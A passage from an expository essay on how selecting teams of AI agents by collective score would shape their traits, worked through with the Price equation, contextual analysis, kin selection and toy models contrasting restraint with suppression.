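# What Selecting AI Agents by Group Results Would Favour

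## How groups of agents come to be selected by their collective results

Group selection occurs when a trait becomes more or less common because some groups of individuals survive or multiply better than others. Biologists have argued about it since the 1960s, mostly with animals in mind. It can also occur among computer programs when someone runs many groups of them and chooses which to keep based on what each group achieved as a whole.

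Suppose an operator runs a hundred teams of AI agents, which are programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. Each team has four members and a shared budget of computing time. At the end of each week, the operator gives every team a single score, without looking at what each member did, and replaces the twenty worst teams with copies of the twenty best. After fifty weeks, the remaining agents might be ones that help their team-mates or use the shared budget sparingly. They might also be ones that take the budget and shut their team-mates out, if teams with one busy member and three idle ones happen to score well. The operator can't tell which of these has happened from the score alone.

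A trait is any property that varies between agents and passes to their copies, such as a habit of sharing results. An agent's fitness is the number of copies it contributes to the next generation (for an animal, the number of surviving offspring). Selection is the change in a trait's frequency that follows when agents with the trait differ in fitness from agents without it. The group criterion is the collective measurement, such as size, yield or total reward, that the operator uses to decide which groups to keep, copy or discard. Selection is between-group when the trait's frequency changes because some groups contribute more to the next generation than others, and within-group when it changes because some members of a group leave more copies than their group-mates.

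Selection between teams and selection within them can favour opposite behaviour. Suppose a contributor spends one unit of effort to produce two units of benefit, which its team of four splits equally. A free-rider takes its share and spends nothing. Team A has three contributors and one free-rider. It produces six units, so everyone receives 1.5; the contributors net 0.5 each, the free-rider nets 1.5, and the team total is 3. Team B has one contributor and three free-riders, and its total is only 1. If the operator deletes B and copies A, contributors go from four agents in eight to six in eight. Yet in both teams a free-rider earns exactly one unit more than a contributor, so if earnings decide who multiplies inside a team, the proportion of contributors falls in both. This is a social dilemma, because each agent gains by not contributing, but all are worse off if none contributes. The Price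 equation adds up the two effects exactly.

### How the next set of groups gets made

An instruction to copy the best teams leaves open how the new teams are formed. The operator could duplicate a winning team member for member, or could pool the members of all the winning teams and form new teams from them at random. The population geneticist Montgomery Slatkin (1977) named these two extremes in *Gene Flow and Genetic Drift in a Species Subject to Frequent Local Extinctions*. In a propagule pool, all the founders of a new group come from one existing group, while in a migrant pool they are a random sample from all the existing groups.

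The choice between a migrant pool and a propagule pool matters because selection between groups requires groups that differ. Slatkin calculated how much new groups differ when they are founded. Let x be the average frequency of a gene, k the number of founders per group, each carrying two copies of the gene, and σ² the variance in the gene's frequency among existing groups. New groups from a migrant pool have a variance of x(1 − x)/2k, which comes only from random sampling of founders. New groups from a propagule pool have that variance plus (1 − 1/2k)σ², so they keep most of the existing differences between groups.

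For agents that carry a single copy of each trait, k replaces 2k. If half the agents are contributors and agents are assigned to teams at random, the share of contributors per team has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points in teams of four and 5 points in teams of a hundred. Large random teams differ so little that removing the worst ones has little effect.

Copying whole groups does not always keep groups different. Slatkin also analysed a case in which groups exchange migrants and new variants keep arising. There, extinction and recolonisation always left the groups more alike than they would otherwise have been. The effect was stronger with the propagule pool than with the migrant pool, because a site refilled from one group becomes a near-duplicate of that group. Neither of Slatkin's models includes selection; they describe only the variation that selection would have to work with.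 The operator who copies the top twenty teams every week will also find the teams growing more alike, since most will soon descend from a few ancestors.

Vessman, Guridi-Fernández and colleagues (2026) note in *Novel artificial selection method improves function of simulated microbial communities* that both methods cause a rapid loss of variability in microbial breeding. Their simulations closely resemble the operator's scheme. They scored 21 communities on how well each broke down toxins, chose the best 7 to found the next 21, and ran 50 such rounds.

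Differences between groups are also useless for selection unless offspring groups inherit them. Group heritability is how closely offspring groups resemble their parent groups in the selected property. Vessman and colleagues use the standard measure, the slope of a line relating average offspring to average parents. At a slope of one, a parent group's advantage passes on in full, and at zero none of it does. Groups of organisms tend to have lower heritability than single organisms because the mix of members can shift between one scoring and the next.

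Mixing can also help altruists. In *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance of whole-group trait altruism in microbial populations*, a model with 49 groups of cells, pooling and redistribution evens out the groups' composition but can also establish the altruistic type in every group. How members travel can determine whether cooperators survive, even when groups are not scored. *Group-selection via aggregative propagule-formation enables cooperative multicellularity in an individual based, spatial model* simulates cooperating and defecting cells that repeatedly colonise new habitats. With no selection for cluster size, only defectors survived when cells dispersed at random, while cooperators always survived when clusters of cells moved together. When random fragments of the population dispersed, which also kept some neighbours together, cooperators had less than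 a 5 per cent chance of surviving.

Starting a new group with only a few founders makes groups differ more, but it can also break up a team that succeeded because of its combination of members. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports an experiment on self-copying computer programs, called digital organisms, in which the number of founders drawn from a successful group varied from 1 to 25. Groups that began with one to three founders performed a less diverse set of tasks.

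The number of rounds matters too. In a few rounds the operator mostly finds the best of the starting teams, whereas over many rounds new traits can arise by mutation and spread. What happens within a round probably matters more. In the microbial case, one round spans several generations of cells, so a strain that contributes little and grows fast can take over a community before anyone measures it. The operator's teams could avoid this if membership stays fixed all week and the operator copies every member of a winning team. No agent could then outbreed its team-mates, and an agent that held back would be copied as often as they were. But if the software lets busy agents create helpers modelled on themselves, within-group selection will occur whether or not the operator intended it.

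### Learning, culling and imitation

Most AI agents also change by learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its internal settings so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. With a shared team reward, every member of a team receives the same number, based on what the team did together. People easily confuse shared team rewards with group selection, and both with imitation of successful individuals. Teams A and B show how much the three differ.

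Training on a group reward changes the existing agents without copying or deleting any of them. A contribution uses one unit and produces two, so it raises the team's total by one, and an agent that learns accurately from that total will learn to contribute. All eight agents could become contributors this way. The practical difficulty is assigning credit. An idle agent gets the same reward as a hard-working one, so it may take a long time to learn that its idleness reduced that reward.

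Selection can act on whole groups without any agent learning. Suppose team A has three contributors and one free-rider. Deleting team B and replacing it with a copy of team A leaves six contributors and two free-riders. The free-rider is copied along with its teammates because their contributions got the team selected.

Under imitation, agents copy whoever earned the most. The top earner of the eight is the free-rider in team A, so if every agent copies it, no contributors remain. The same eight agents can therefore end up with eight contributors, six or none, depending on which process the operator has set up.

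Population-based training, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2017, combines learning with selection. Many agents learn in parallel. At intervals the weaker ones copy the settings of stronger ones, with small random changes, and learning resumes. Whether this is group selection depends on what is scored and what is copied. It is group selection with learning added if a team's result decides whether the whole team survives, but selection among individuals if each agent survives on its own score, even when the agents play in teams.

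In "group relative policy optimization", a method for training language models that the company DeepSeek published in 2024, the "group" is a batch of answers that one model writes to the same question. The method scores each answer, subtracts the batch's average score, divides by the spread of the scores, and makes the above-average answers more likely. Despite the name, this is not group selection, because the batches don't compete with one another and none survives or disappears as a unit.

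### Wynne-Edwards and the objections of the 1960s

The best-known prediction about group selection is that it produces restraint. V. C. Wynne-Edwards, a zoologist at the University of Aberdeen, made this prediction in a 1962 book and again in a chapter of Glass's conference volume *Genetics* (1968).

Wynne-Edwards started from food that renews itself slowly. A beaver can fell an aspen in an hour, but the tree takes perhaps twenty years to grow. To live off the annual growth, beavers can cut no more than about one stem in 7,000 on an average day, so their food looks limitless even when there is none to spare. Animals that bred until they felt hunger would already have damaged the supply. He concluded that many species keep their numbers down while food still seems plentiful, because their members compete for something other than food, such as territory or rank, and the losers don't breed.

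His main example was the Scottish red grouse. Each autumn the cocks divide the moor into territories within a few mornings, and birds without a place are pushed to the margins. He estimated that about 18 per cent of the established birds died in a standard year, while all of the others did. He was struck by how readily the losers gave way. He reasoned that an animal pursuing its own advantage should come back and fight, since it had nothing to lose. He saw no explanation except that populations without such conventions had died out. He compared populations to football teams, which can prove themselves only by playing other teams.

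The word "restraint" fits his evidence less well than one might expect, because some of what he described as populations limiting themselves is some members suppressing the reproduction of others. The grouse on the moor evict other grouse. He also cited guppies, which keep their numbers steady in a tank by eating the surplus young, but the guppy that does the eating isn't limiting its own breeding in any obvious sense.

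Critics mostly attacked the mechanism rather than the natural history. In *Group Selection and Kin Selection*, John Maynard Smith (1964) granted that Wynne-Edwards had argued persuasively that behaviour is important in regulating animal numbers, and asked how far group selection was likely to have produced that behaviour. He based his answer on an imaginary species of mouse that lives in haystacks, which is described in detail in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, a series sympathetic to group selection. One fertilised female founds the colony in each haystack, bringing four copies of a gene, two of her own and two from her mate. The gene has a docile and an aggressive form. If even one of the four copies is aggressive, the aggressive form has completely replaced the docile one by the time the mice leave. Haystacks that start with four docile copies send out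 more mice. Mice from all the haystacks then mix and mate, and the cycle begins again.

Docility spreads only if all-docile haystacks are much more productive than the others. If the docile gene has frequency p, only a fraction p⁴ of haystacks start out all docile, and every other haystack sends out only aggressive mice. If an all-docile haystack sends out b mice for each one from an aggressive haystack, the docile frequency after one cycle is bp⁴/(bp⁴ + 1 − p⁴), which exceeds p only when b is greater than (1 + p + p² + p³)/p³. All-docile haystacks therefore have to be more than fifteen times as productive when half the genes are docile, and more than four times as productive even when nearly all of them are.

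Much of that severity comes from the assumption, noted in a second instalment from ProSocial World (2022), that the docile gene is as disadvantaged as possible within mixed groups. If the mice left after two generations instead of many, mixed haystacks would still export some docile genes, and group selection would succeed more easily. The criticism seems right to that extent. The model shows only that group selection fails when selection within groups has time to run to completion.

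George C. Williams argued in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) that biologists should credit a trait to group selection only when selection among individuals can't account for it. A herd of deer, for example, may escape wolves well simply because each deer runs fast, without any selection among herds. The grouse's submissiveness may well fail this test. Wynne-Edwards himself reported that when a territory owner died or was shot, a waiting subordinate soon took its place, so giving way and waiting might have been a loser's best remaining chance to breed. The operator faces the same problem, because teams can improve over fifty weeks for reasons unrelated to the culling. Vessman and colleagues guard against this by running parallel lines in which seven randomly chosen communities go forward.

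To the objection that selfish types would spread inside groups, Wynne-Edwards replied that he thought the genetics of social behaviour too complicated for quick change. He expected any group in which selfishness did spread to go extinct sooner or later. But a selfish type that reaches neighbouring groups before then will outlive the group it ruined. He answered that local populations exchange very few genes. In an interview for Web of Stories, Maynard Smith recalled a long talk in Oxford with the biologists David Lack, Niko Tinbergen and Arthur Cain, who agreed with him that the theory was interesting but false because it had the group structure wrong. They wanted to distinguish it from W. D. Hamilton's idea that help can evolve among relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes, and the name "kin selection" for Hamilton's idea came out of that evening's talk.

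That objection concerns how animals live in the wild. A breeder can impose the structure that nature may lack by sealing the groups off from one another and killing the losing groups on schedule, before their members can spread. Experimenters began doing this with flour beetles in the 1970s.

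## The Price equation: separating change between groups from change within them

The Price equation measures selection between groups and selection within them separately, then adds the two. George Price published it in 1970 and extended it to groups in 1972. The equation comes from counting who descended from whom and assumes nothing about genes, so it holds for copied programs as well as for animals.

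### Deriving the equation

Take a population of agents that live in groups, and count it before and after one round of copying. These quantities describe each group g:

- q_g is the share of the whole population that belongs to the group before copying.
- p_g is the frequency of the trait in the group, from 0 (no member has it) to 1 (every member does).
- W_g is the group's fitness, meaning the average number of copies its members leave.
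- q_g′ is the share of the new population that descends from the group.
- p_g′ is the trait's frequency among those descendants, and Δp_g = p_g′ − p_g is the change.

Without a subscript, p and W are averages over the whole population, so p = Σ q_g p_g and W = Σ q_g W_g, where Σ means adding up over all the groups. The overall frequency after copying, minus the frequency before, is

Δp = Σ q_g′ p_g′ − Σ q_g p_g.

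Writing p_g′ as p_g + Δp_g and collecting terms gives

Δp = Σ (q_g′ − q_g) p_g + Σ q_g′ Δp_g.

*The Price equation program* (Frank, 2018) compares this step to the product rule in calculus. First the group sizes change while each group's make-up stays fixed, then the make-up changes while the sizes stay at their new values.

A group's share of the new population depends on how its fitness compares with the average, so q_g′ = q_g W_g / W. Substituting that gives

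Δp = [Σ q_g (W_g − W) p_g + Σ q_g W_g Δp_g] / W.

The sum containing W_g − W is the covariance of fitness and trait frequency across groups. It is positive if groups with more of the trait tend to leave more copies per member. The other sum is an average, which statisticians write as E. The result is the two-level Price equation:

Δp = [Cov(W_g, p_g) + E(W_g Δp_g)] / W.

Cov(W_g, p_g) is the between-group term, and E(W_g Δp_g) is the within-group term, which averages the change inside groups and gives more weight to groups with more descendants.

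The within-group term can be opened up in the same way. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, does this by applying the equation again to the members of a single group. Let x be 1 for a member with the trait and 0 for a member without it, and let w be the number of copies the member leaves. Then

W_g Δp_g = Cov(w, x) + E(w Δx),

where the covariance and the average now run over the members of group g. Δx is the difference between an agent and its own copies. If copying is exact, Δx is zero, and all that remains is the covariance between having the trait and leaving copies, which is within-group selection.

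The Price equation counts a group's descendants as part of that group wherever they end up, so it works for a migrant pool as well as a propagule pool.

### A trait that loses in every team and still spreads

Suppose there are two teams of ten agents. An agent that neither gives nor receives help leaves ten copies. Each contributor gives up ten of its own copies and enables its team to leave twenty extra, two for each member including itself. Contributing is altruistic because the contributor loses eight copies on balance. Team A has nine contributors and one free-rider, while Team B has one contributor and nine free-riders.

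In team A, each contributor leaves 18 copies and the free-rider leaves 28. In team B, the contributor leaves 2 and each free-rider leaves 12. Contributors make up 162 of the 190 copies from team A, so their share falls from 90 to 85.3 per cent. They make up 2 of the 110 copies from team B, where their share falls from 10 to 1.8 per cent. Yet they make up 164 of the two teams' 300 copies, so their overall share rises from 50 to 54.7 per cent.

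Fitness is 19 in team A and 11 in team B, averaging 15. Team A is above average by 4 in fitness and by 0.4 in the frequency of contributors. Team B is below average by the same amounts, so the between-group term is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The within-group term is −0.9, since W_g Δp_g is −0.9 in each team. The two terms sum to 0.7, and dividing by the average fitness of 15 gives the rise of 0.047.

The rise would not last if the teams kept growing. A's descendants would soon make up nearly the whole population, and the share of contributors within A would keep falling until hardly any remained. If the operator instead replaces team B with an exact duplicate of team A, the within-group term is zero and the share of contributors rises from 50 to 90 per cent.

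### How much of a group's advantage its offspring keep

Most operators would score a team's output without tracking any particular trait. Animal breeders predict the effect of this kind of selection with the formula R = h²S. The selection differential, S, is how far the average of the chosen parents exceeds the average of all the candidates. The response, R, is how far the average moves in the next generation. For groups, h² is group heritability, the slope of the regression of offspring groups' scores on their parent groups' scores. If a hundred teams average 60 points, the twenty chosen as parents average 80, and the slope is 0.3, then S is 20, R is 6, and the new teams should average 66.

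Frank's 2012 paper obtains the formula for individual organisms from a rearranged Price equation, and the same algebra works if the units are groups. Let z_g be a group's score and z_g′ the average score of its offspring groups. Then

Δz = Cov(W_g, z_g′)/W + E(Δz_g).

If offspring scores follow parent scores along a straight line of slope h², the covariance part equals h²S. E(Δz_g) is the average change that would occur even if every group reproduced equally.

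The breeders' formula leaves out E(Δz_g), which can be a serious omission for groups. Suppose the score is the share of contributors in each of the two ten-agent teams. The selection differential is 0.107, and the slope is 1.04 because both teams lose contributors and end up slightly further apart than they started. The formula therefore predicts a rise of 0.111, more than twice the true rise, because it omits an E(Δz_g) of −0.065. High group heritability means that groups keep their differences, but free-riders can still gain in every group. This is one reason to run unselected lines alongside selected ones, as Vessman and colleagues did with their simulated microbes. Researchers have also measured the slope in groups of fish.

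### Why assortment helps

When half of a population has a trait, the variance of the trait is 0.25. How the agents are grouped only changes how much of that variance is between groups and how much is within them. With two teams of ten, if nine agents in one team and one in the other have the trait, the variance is 0.16 between teams and 0.09 within them. If six in one team and four in the other have it, the variance is 0.01 between teams and 0.24 within them.

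In the second arrangement, contributors fall from 50 to 34.7 per cent in a single round. The costs, benefits and total of 300 copies are the same as before, but the between-group term falls from 1.6 to 0.1 and the within-group term from −0.9 to −2.4. Kramer and Meunier (2016) explain in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* that assortment makes groups more uniform internally, which leaves less variation for within-group selection to act on and more for between-group selection.

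In this simple case, contributors increase overall exactly when F, the fraction of the variance that lies between groups, is greater than the cost of contributing divided by the total benefit. Here that threshold is 10/20, or one half. F is 0.64 in the nine-and-one arrangement and 0.04 in the six-and-four arrangement.

Randomly assigning agents to teams of ten gives an F of only about 0.1. A contribution that reduced the contributor's copies by ten would then have to add more than a hundred across the team for contributors to gain. The contributor's own tenth of those would exceed the ten it lost, so contributing would no longer be altruism. Between-group selection therefore can't favour altruism in a single round of random teams. An operator who wants altruism needs a way to keep contributors together, such as founding each new team from one old one.

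### Groups of identical copies

Assortment is complete when every member of a group is a copy of the same founder. F is then 1 and the within-group term is zero, because a trait that all members share can't give any of them an advantage over the rest. *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Shelton and Michod, 2020) analyses this case with models based on green algae related to *Volvox*. In the simplest colonial species, each colony is a few cells grown from a single cell, so the models treat all the cells of a colony as identical.

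In such colonies the Price equation assigns all selection to the between-group term. This can be misleading, because a trait may spread among colonies only because it would help a cell living alone. Shelton and Michod isolate this effect using counterfactual fitness, the fitness a cell would have outside any group. They attribute the change that solitary fitness would have produced to individual selection, and count only the rest as specific to groups. In their model, a cell must balance growth against the risk of dying, and belonging to a larger colony lowers that risk. Colony life therefore favours a different balance from solitary life, and the cells become worse at living alone.

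Four instances of one language model start out much like the cells of such a colony. They diverge when a copying error or a random change alters one agent's settings, or when agents learn from different experiences. Selection within the team begins once agents pass these differences to their copies and the differences affect how many copies each agent leaves.

Founding every team from a single agent, as these algae found every colony from a single cell, removes the differences within teams again at the start of each round. It also exposes free-riders, which in a mixed team can live off the contributors. A team founded by a free-rider consists of ten free-riders, so its score suffers.

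### Two ways of dividing the same change

Biologists who study groups in the field often use contextual analysis instead of the Price equation. It is a regression that predicts an individual's fitness from its own trait, x, and the average trait of its group, X:

w = constant + c₁x + c₂X.

The coefficient c₁ measures the effect of an individual's own trait when the group's average is held fixed, and c₂ measures the effect of the group's average on individuals with the same trait. Contextual analysis treats c₁Var(x) as individual selection and c₂Var(X) as group selection, where Var means variance. The Price equation divides the same total into c₁[Var(x) − Var(X)] within groups and (c₁ + c₂)Var(X) between them.

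For the contributors, c₁ is −10 and c₂ is 20. Two other traits show the disagreement. In the first case, carriers of the trait are fast workers, which each leave 20 copies in any team, while slow workers each leave 10. In the second, carriers are grabbers. Every team has a budget of exactly 150 copies, and a grabber always gets ten more than a team-mate that doesn't grab. In both cases, team A has nine carriers and team B has one. Dividing the totals in the last column by 15 gives the change in frequency.

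| Trait | Between groups (Price) | Within groups (Price) | Group effect (contextual) | Individual effect (contextual) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing | 1.6 | −0.9 | 3.2 | −2.5 | 0.7 |
| Working fast | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Grabbing | 0 | 0.9 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

For fast workers, the Price equation gives a between-group term of 1.6, while contextual analysis gives a group effect of zero. Contextual analysis seems right here, because a worker's speed doesn't help its team-mates. Williams's herd of fast deer is the same case. Team A leaves 190 copies and team B leaves 110, as they did with the contributors, so the totals alone don't distinguish altruists from fast workers.

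The results are reversed for grabbers. Both teams leave 150 copies, so the between-group term is zero. Contextual analysis still gives a group effect of −1.6, because any given agent does worse in a team full of grabbers. Biologists call this situation soft selection. *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* (Thies and Watson, 2021) reports that most researchers who have considered the discrepancy see no group selection here, since grabbing only shifts copies from one group member to another. Some disagree because an individual's success does depend on its group.

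Thies and Watson trace the disagreement to different assumptions about causes. Contextual analysis treats the individual effect of a trait as absolute, so a fast worker gets ten extra copies for its speed whatever group it is in. The Price equation, read causally, treats the individual effect as success relative to group-mates, so individual effects cancel out within each group. Each method subtracts the individual effect, as it defines it, from an individual's fitness and attributes the rest to the group.

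One of their examples, taken from the philosopher Samir Okasha, makes it hard to believe that either method is always correct. Each body is a group of two gene variants, which can be A or B. Bodies with two As leave four sex cells, mixed bodies leave three, and bodies with two Bs leave two. In mixed bodies, A cheats and gets into two of the three. Every A therefore leaves two copies and every B leaves one, whatever its partner. The pattern is the same as with the workers, where carriers leave twice as many copies as the rest in any company, and contextual analysis again gives no group effect. But this time bodies really do differ in output and A does cheat its partner, so the Price equation gives the better answer.

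If the same pattern of fitness requires opposite answers in different cases, no statistical test can determine which method to use. The choice depends on how the trait works, and Thies and Watson argue that learning this requires intervening in the system. Their main example is the water strider, an insect whose aggressive males mate more often but drive females away from the patch. Contextual analysis is suitable if females avoid mild males regardless of who else is around, and the Price equation is suitable if males compete within a patch for a limited number of females. An operator of AI agents can intervene much more easily than a field biologist can. For example, the operator could give every agent a private budget and see whether the grabbers still do better than the others.

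Gardner objects to contextual analysis on other grounds. It measures the fitness of individuals throughout, so in his view it doesn't capture group selection in any traditional sense. This matters when reading field studies such as *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* (Philson, Martin and Blumstein, 2025), which applied contextual analysis to 19 years of observations of yellow-bellied marmots, a large ground squirrel. Selection on the social structure of groups was at least as strong as selection on individual social behaviour. For example, females with fewer social partners reproduced better, and adult females in groups with more closed circles of companions were less likely to survive hibernation. But Philson and colleagues explicitly do not claim that groups have fitness of their own. Their result means that a marmot's group affects its chances of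 surviving and reproducing, and is not evidence that some colonies replaced others.

Price's division is the more natural one for an operator who keeps and discards whole teams, because the operator selects on differences in output between teams. But as the example of the fast workers illustrates, a large between-group term shows only that the better teams had more of the trait. It does not show whether the trait had any group-level effect.

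### Is group selection just kin selection?

Hamilton's theory of kin selection explains altruism without reference to groups. A helping trait spreads if rb is greater than c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness. In the modern version of the theory, r is a statistical measure of how much more likely helpers are than non-helpers to have a helper as a partner. Relatives usually have a high r, but anything that brings helpers together can raise it.

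An example from Kramer and Meunier allows a direct comparison of the two theories. Individuals live in pairs and leave three offspring each, but an altruist gives its partner four more and has one fewer itself. Suppose there are eight pairs: three of altruists, three of non-altruists and two mixed. Six of the eight altruists have an altruist partner, as do two of the eight non-altruists, so r is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Hamilton's rule gives 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1, and multiplying by the variance of the trait, 0.25, gives 0.25. The Price equation for groups gives a between-group term of 0.5625 and a within-group term of −0.3125, which also add up to 0.25. Both methods show altruists increasing from 50 to 55.6 per cent.

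The two calculations agree because both start from the covariance between trait and fitness over the whole population and then split it in different ways. Gardner concludes that kin selection and group selection describe the same process, and that decades of debate were "largely over nothing". Kramer and Meunier report that most biologists accept the equivalence, but note that it holds only if a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members and groups do not overlap.

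The dissenters have a stronger case than Gardner's verdict suggests, though it is more about how useful the theories are than whether the algebra is right. One complaint is that Hamilton's rule fails when benefits don't add up. Suppose r is 0.1, the benefit (b) is four offspring, the cost (c) is one, and two altruists who are paired together each get a bonus of two. Altruists then decline while they are rare but increase once they exceed about 22 per cent of the population, whereas the simple rule predicts that they always decline. Defenders reply that b and c should be regression coefficients, which take the bonus into account. The rule then holds, but the coefficients change as altruists become more common, and critics doubt that such quantities explain anything. Kramer and Meunier answer that Van Veelen and colleagues, who pressed this objection, had compared a general theory of group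 selection with a narrow version of kin selection.

Burton Simon and colleagues raise a different objection, which Kramer and Meunier also discuss. Real groups split, merge and die at irregular times, but the Price equation covers a single interval. Two descriptions might agree over each short interval yet lead to different theories of what happens in the long run. This objection matters less when an operator culls all the teams on the same day each week. It would matter more if teams could split or recruit new members at any time.

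Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 studies of models in this field, 68 of which took a position on equivalence. Only three rejected it outright and twelve accepted it without reservation. Another fourteen accepted the mathematical equivalence but held that the theories explain different things, and 39 held that the answer depends on the case. One of the two researchers classified all the studies, and the search covered only titles and keywords, so the exact proportions deserve little weight. Still, they seem right in their main conclusion, that being able to translate one formula into another does not show that the two formulas identify the same causes.

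Much of this dispute does not matter to an operator, because raising F helps altruists in the same way whether one calls it the between-group share of the variance or the relatedness of team-mates.

### Where learning enters

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the equation to learning agents. In place of a trait's frequency he puts θ, the internal settings that a learning program adjusts. The equation keeps its form:

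W Δθ = Cov(W_g, θ_g) + E(W_g Δθ_g).

What agents learn during a group's lifetime belongs in the within-group term, E(W_g Δθ_g), provided they pass it on. Frank writes the change in each group as a sum of K updates, one for each learning step between two rounds of group selection. Each update is a push towards better performance, multiplied by a factor that sets the size and direction of the step, plus any bias, such as momentum from earlier steps.

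If agents don't pass on what they learn, learning affects only fitness. Suppose θ is an agent's probability of contributing, and a week of training on the team's reward raises it from 0.5 to 0.7. Δθ_g is 0.2 if the operator copies the trained agents as they are. If the operator instead copies them with their original settings, Δθ_g is zero, and the training matters only if it raised the team's score and therefore W_g.

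Learning can steer selection even when it is not inherited. Frank describes a simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, which he simplifies to strings of twenty binary digits with a single successful target. A random string has about one chance in a million of matching the target, and near misses count as failures, so selection has almost no differences in success to act on. Hinton and Nowlan let each string try random changes during its lifetime but pass on only its original digits. Strings that began closer to the target hit it more often and left more copies, so selection could move the population towards it step by step.

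The operator's choice of copying method affects how to read the within-group term. Population-based training copies an agent's learned settings, so whatever agents learn about their team-mates passes to the next round. If each agent learns from its own earnings, all the members of a team may learn to free-ride. The within-group term will then be negative even though no agent left more copies than any other. Expanding the equation down to individual agents separates within-group selection, which appears in Cov(w, x), from changes in the agents themselves, which appear in E(w Δx).

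### What the equation leaves out

The Price equation describes change over one round. Applying it to the next round requires the new fitnesses and the new make-up of the groups, which the equation does not supply. Frank points out that any method starting from the same information would have the same limitation. A model that specifies how agents interact can predict many rounds ahead, and the Price equation can then split each predicted change into change between groups and change within them.

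Critics have called the equation empty because it is true by definition. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than the other side. Gardner replied that a child learning football needs to be told exactly that. Both points are fair, because the equation defines what it means for a trait to win by selection between groups but doesn't explain how a trait does so.

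The equation also contains no information about behaviour. In the two ten-agent teams, a between-group term of 1.6 came from altruism in one case and from individual speed in the other. It could also come from animals that hold back their own breeding or from animals that eat their neighbours' young, provided that groups with more of them score better. To find out which behaviour produced the term, someone has to look at what the members of the winning groups do.

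## Why restraint and suppression can earn the same group score

Two groups can earn the same score even if their members behave in opposite ways. Two simple models, with numbers invented for illustration, show how. The operator wants small populations in the first model and a large total harvest in the second.

### An illustrative model: selecting for small populations

Suppose an operator starts each group with ten founders and keeps the groups that end up smallest. A normal founder leaves ten offspring, and a restrainer leaves only five. A cannibal destroys six of its group-mates' offspring and, because it is better fed, has one extra of its own. The losses fall evenly on its nine group-mates, so each loses an average of two-thirds of an offspring to every cannibal.

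In a group of five restrainers and five normal founders, the restrainers leave 25 offspring and the others leave 50. The group ends at 75, and the restrainers' share falls from 50 to 33.3 per cent. In a group of five cannibals and five normal founders, each cannibal gains one offspring and loses 2.67 to the other four cannibals, which leaves it with 8.33. Each normal founder loses 3.33 and keeps 6.67. This group also ends at 75, but the cannibals' share rises from 50 to 55.6 per cent.

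If either group is paired with a group of ten normal founders, which ends at 100, five of the 20 founders, or 25 per cent, carry the unusual trait. The operator discards the larger group and founds two new groups at random from the smaller one. The trait's overall share rises from 25 per cent to 33.3 per cent for restraint and to 55.6 per cent for cannibalism.

To apply the Price equation, we count only the descendants that become founders as copies. The smaller group then has a fitness of 2 and the larger a fitness of 0.

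| Trait | Final group size | Between-group term | Within-group term | Change in overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 75 | +0.25 | −0.167 | +0.083 |
| Cannibalism | 75 | +0.25 | +0.056 | +0.306 |

Each restrainer makes its group smaller by five, and so does each cannibal, which removes six offspring and adds one. A group with restrainers therefore always ends up the same size as a group with equally many cannibals. The size is 75 with five carriers and 50 when all ten founders are carriers, so an operator who only counts members can't tell the two traits apart.

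The two traits need different amounts of culling to spread. A group needs two restrainers for every normal founder just to produce equal numbers of both. Suppose half the population are restrainers, founders join groups at random, and every group that the operator keeps supplies the same number of new founders. If the operator keeps only the groups with six or more restrainers, about 38 per cent of all groups, restraint only holds its share at 50 per cent. With milder culling, it declines. Cannibals gain in every mixed group, so they would spread even if the operator chose groups at random. They would do so even without the extra offspring, because each cannibal's attacks kill the young of other members but not its own. So if both traits are available, selection for small populations will probably produce cannibals.

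### An illustrative model: selecting for total harvest

Five agents draw on a shared stock, such as a fishery. Each chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and their efforts add up to E. Each unit of effort brings in 12 − 2E, because the stock thins out as the agents work it harder, so the total harvest is E(12 − 2E). If all five work at full effort, E is 5 and they harvest only 10. The harvest is highest, at 18, when E is 3. A team can reach this if all five agents work at 60 per cent effort, or if three work at full effort and shut the other two out.

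| Team | Total effort | Total harvest | Harvest per agent | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at full effort | 5 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| All at 60 per cent effort | 3 | 18 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Three at full effort, two shut out | 3 | 18 | 6 for three, 0 for two | 0 |

An operator who ranks teams by total harvest can't tell restraint from exclusion. Ranking teams by how their worst-off member fares distinguishes the two and puts exclusion below the free-for-all. But that criterion requires a record of what each agent received, and it doesn't count any gain that fails to reach the worst-off member.

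Restraint is also less stable than suppression. If one of the five restrained agents goes to full effort, it earns 5.2 instead of 3.6, and the other four drop to 3.12. The team's total falls by less than 2 per cent, from 18 to 17.68, so the group criterion hardly penalises the change. None of the three insiders in the excluding team can gain this way, because they are already at full effort. The excluded agents would still like to get back in, and one that succeeded would earn 4 and reduce each insider's earnings from 6 to 4.

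The model assumes that insiders lose no harvest by keeping them out. If each insider gave up one unit of harvest to stand guard, the team would earn 15, which is less than under restraint but still much more than in the free-for-all. Selecting teams by total harvest would then favour restraint only if some teams had already achieved it.

Some agents can exclude others even if they are all the same kind. All five could follow the same rule, for example that the first three to arrive block the other two. They would then all carry the same trait, so the within-group term would be zero, and every copy of the team would also exclude two of its members.

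### Other ways to reach a good score

Groups could also score well in several other ways. The table shows how each usually affects the two Price terms, assuming that members who end up with more resources leave more copies.

| Mechanism | What the agent does | Between-group term | Within-group term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Breeds or consumes less | Positive if overuse or crowding lowers the score | Negative |
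| Help | Pays to benefit its group-mates | Positive | Negative, unless enough of the benefit returns to the helper |
| Policing | Pays to stop members who gain at the group's expense | Positive | Negative for policing, but it weakens selection for the behaviour it targets |
| Exploitation | Gains by harming group-mates | Negative, unless the harm raises the score | Positive |
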